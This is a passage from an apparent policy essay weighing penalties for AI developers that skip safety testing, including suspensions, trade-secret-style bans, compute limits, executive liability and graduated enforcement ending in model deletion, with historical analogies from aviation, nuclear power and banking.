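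FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives one forecaster's estimate of the longer-term damage. Its central forecast of Anthropic's stock-market value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the bottom of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the suspension. Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors that similar government action could happen again and do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

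Some of the harm fell on others. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity, according to the policy institute CEPA.

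The effect on other developers is harder to judge. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, as the government had asked. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, but the company may have been responding to the government's request instead.

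The episode is also weak evidence about deterring recklessness, because officials acted on national-security grounds and did not have to prove that Anthropic had ignored a serious danger. Anthropic found in tests that several older and rival models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Yet according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order.

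The Council on Foreign Relations describes another theory, that officials objected to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Developers that think the order was political have a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but not necessarily to test their models more carefully.

### Longer suspensions in other industries

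Suspensions in other industries have sometimes lasted much longer. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The US regulator did not let the plane fly again until November 2020. By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. It later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for misleading regulators, little more than 1 per cent of that amount.

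In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the regulator grounded 171 aircraft. The earlier, very expensive suspension of the 737 MAX had therefore not ensured that Boeing would keep building its aircraft carefully, although it may have prevented other faults.

Boeing's suspension followed two disasters, but a regulator can also act on dangerous conduct alone. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years. An AI agency with similar power could suspend a developer for running a dangerous test, without waiting for the test to cause harm.

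The best evidence that the speed of punishment matters comes from driving-licence suspensions. In 2007 Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina compared suspension laws in 46 American states. They found that suspending a licence soon after a driver failed a breath test reduced alcohol-related involvement in fatal crashes by about 5 per cent, while suspending it only after a conviction had no clear effect.

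### A ban as long as the unfair lead

Under trade-secret law, a ban on selling a product should last as long as the company would have needed to develop it legitimately. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated this rule in *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd* (1991). McCain began producing curly fries in December 1990, after hiring a contractor who was also making spiral cutting blades for its rival Lamb-Weston. Lamb-Weston sued the next month. By late March, before any trial, a judge had barred McCain from selling the fries anywhere in the world for eight months. The appeals court upheld the ban.

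By the same rule, a developer that skipped four months of testing would have to stop selling its leading model for four months. That would cost it $2 billion, the same amount it had gained, so the ban alone would not deter unless the developer was effectively 100 per cent certain to receive it. If a court also took the $2 billion the developer had already earned, the total loss would be $4 billion, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter.

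The developer would object that the court was punishing it twice for the same advantage. Judge David Hamilton answered a similar objection in the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a July trade-secret case described by Faegre Drinker (2026). He argued that a court can make a company pay the research costs it saved in the past and also forbid it to use the secret in future, because the two remedies address different periods. However, Hamilton was writing only for himself. The majority overturned the judgment, which included a $40 million award, and ordered a new trial.

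A temporary ban is more effective in a close race. If two developers are competing for a lead worth $10 billion, a ban that gives the lead to a careful rival deters when p is above 0.375, the same threshold as for destruction. The court could apply the ban to whatever model the developer was selling by then, so the developer could not avoid it by replacing the original model. The ban would also have to cover internal use, or the developer could spend the four months using the model to build its successor.

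Courts seldom measure an unfair lead this carefully. In *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*, Oswald (2024) found that most permanent injunctions in federal cases from 2009 to 2022 had no stated end date. More than a fifth had one, and those lasted just under two and a half years on average, which is longer than most leading AI models stay competitive.

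Some courts refuse a ban even after finding that a company misused a trade secret, as in *Citcon v. RiverPay* (Lanham and Tavernier, *Ninth Circuit Issues Decision on Trade Secret Injunctive Relief*). A model state law lets courts extend an injunction to remove a remaining commercial advantage, but the federal trade-secret act has no such provision, according to Cundiff et al. (2017), in *Getting the Remedy Just Right*. An AI law could set the length of a ban in advance, for example at two months for every month of required testing that a developer skipped.

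### Limiting computing power

Limits on computing power would be harder to evade than a destruction order, because a developer can't copy chips the way it can copy a model's weights, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Seized chips also keep their value, so the state could sell them and waste little.

But leading developers rent many of their chips, and seizing those would punish the companies that own them. An agency could instead order cloud companies to limit how much computing power a developer uses for training. Perez proposes an emergency power to stop dangerous AI systems through the infrastructure they run on, and some of the same mechanisms could be used to impose these limits.

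A limit on training chips could strengthen a destruction order by slowing the rebuild. In the example based on Anthropic's accounts, halving the chips available for training would lengthen the training run from three months to six and the whole rebuild from four to seven. The developer's loss would rise from $8.3 billion to $14.3 billion, and p would have to exceed 0.56 instead of 0.96. Inspectors would have to check that the developer was not training on chips it claimed to be using for customers. The limit could also slow useful safety research.

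### Personal liability for executives

Suppose an executive who owns no shares collects a $10 million bonus for an early launch and then leaves. Even if a destruction order were sure to follow three years later, it might cost this person nothing. A personal fine of $50 million would deter the executive if the chance of receiving it were above 20 per cent. The executive would have to be able to pay the fine, and the law would have to stop the company or an insurer from paying it instead.

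Banking provides some of the best evidence on personal liability. Some American states once made shareholders of a failed bank liable for more than they had invested. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Distress was 29 per cent more common among banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability.

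*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, examined how managers' personal exposure to losses affects the risks they take. Between 1867 and 1880, new marital property laws in New England protected some of the family wealth of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The study suggests that managers take fewer risks when their own families can lose money, although a small bank's manager had more control over the bank's risks than most executives at an AI developer have over the company's.

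Executives whom regulators catch already lose a great deal. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for misleading company accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the time enforcement ended, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and 28 per cent faced criminal charges. But authorities often punish only the company. Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in 104 of the 306 cases in which companies made deferred or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014.

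Proving what a chief executive knew is difficult, especially if subordinates keep bad news to themselves. A law could require a named executive to certify that the company had completed its safety tests and disclosed the results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a similar certification for company accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false one. The first chief executive tried under it, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 despite a $2.7 billion accounting fraud at the company. A certification rule still makes it harder for an executive to claim that someone else was responsible for safety.

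### What destruction could add

Destruction could add deterrence where the law caps fines. If the largest fine is $1 million, a court that can order destruction can threaten the developer with a much greater loss. But a legislature willing to authorise destruction could raise the cap instead, so destruction has a clearer advantage when a court can already order it and the legislature won't allow larger fines.

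The threat of destruction could add deterrence when an outside backer would pay the developer's fine. Ordinary investors would want shares in return, so the existing owners would still lose money. But a government that wanted a national champion, or a cloud company that wanted to keep a large customer, might pay without asking for much. Such a backer could also pay for retraining, but the developer would still lose months of time.

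Lost time matters most to a founder who values the model above its market price. Suppose a twelve-month rebuild would mean a loss of $7 billion at market value, and the founder would give up another $3 billion, beyond the profit the model earns, to keep it for that year. The rebuild would then feel like a $10 billion loss, while a fine based on market value would be only $7 billion. Destruction would have this effect even if the court did not know how much the founder valued the model. However, a twelve-month suspension would impose the same delay without the cost of retraining, so destruction would be better only if the founder would disobey the suspension.

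Destruction also has an advantage when a model is too dangerous even to store, because fines and suspensions leave the weights intact and someone could steal them.

### Deletion as the last step

A law could reserve deletion for this kind of danger and for developers that disobey lesser orders. It could, for example, punish missing safety records with fines, skipped tests with fines and suspensions, and reckless releases with longer bans and personal penalties. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a similar "enforcement pyramid", in which regulators start with persuasion and use harsher measures against companies that do not cooperate, up to revoking their licences.

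Graduated penalties can restore marginal deterrence. When a small shortcut worth $0.5 billion and a dangerous one worth $2 billion carried the same 25 per cent chance of destruction, the developer chose the dangerous one. Suppose the small shortcut instead carries a 25 per cent chance of a $2.4 billion fine, and the dangerous one carries the same chance of destruction plus a $2 billion fine. The developer then expects to lose $0.1 billion from the small shortcut and $0.25 billion from the dangerous one. It does best by taking neither, but would prefer the small one if it had to take one.

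A $9 billion fine for the dangerous shortcut would have the same effect as deletion, so a graduated scheme needs deletion only when the developer can't pay or the law doesn't allow such a fine. The threat of deletion can still make the lower steps more effective, because a developer that ignores a suspension could then lose its model. But the threat must be credible, because if developers expect the agency to stop at suspension whatever they do, the two worst offences bring the same punishment. There is then no marginal deterrence, meaning no added penalty to discourage a developer from committing the worse offence instead of the lesser one.

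The scheme could also give developers a way to avoid deletion. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that a model derived mainly from an unlawfully trained one should count as tainted unless its developer can show an independent origin or a "curative rebuild". A safety law could adapt this by postponing deletion while the developer trained a replacement under supervision. Customers could keep using the old model in the meantime if it was safe enough to run. But the developer would then lose little more than the cost of retraining, so the court would need to add a fine to keep the threat as strong.
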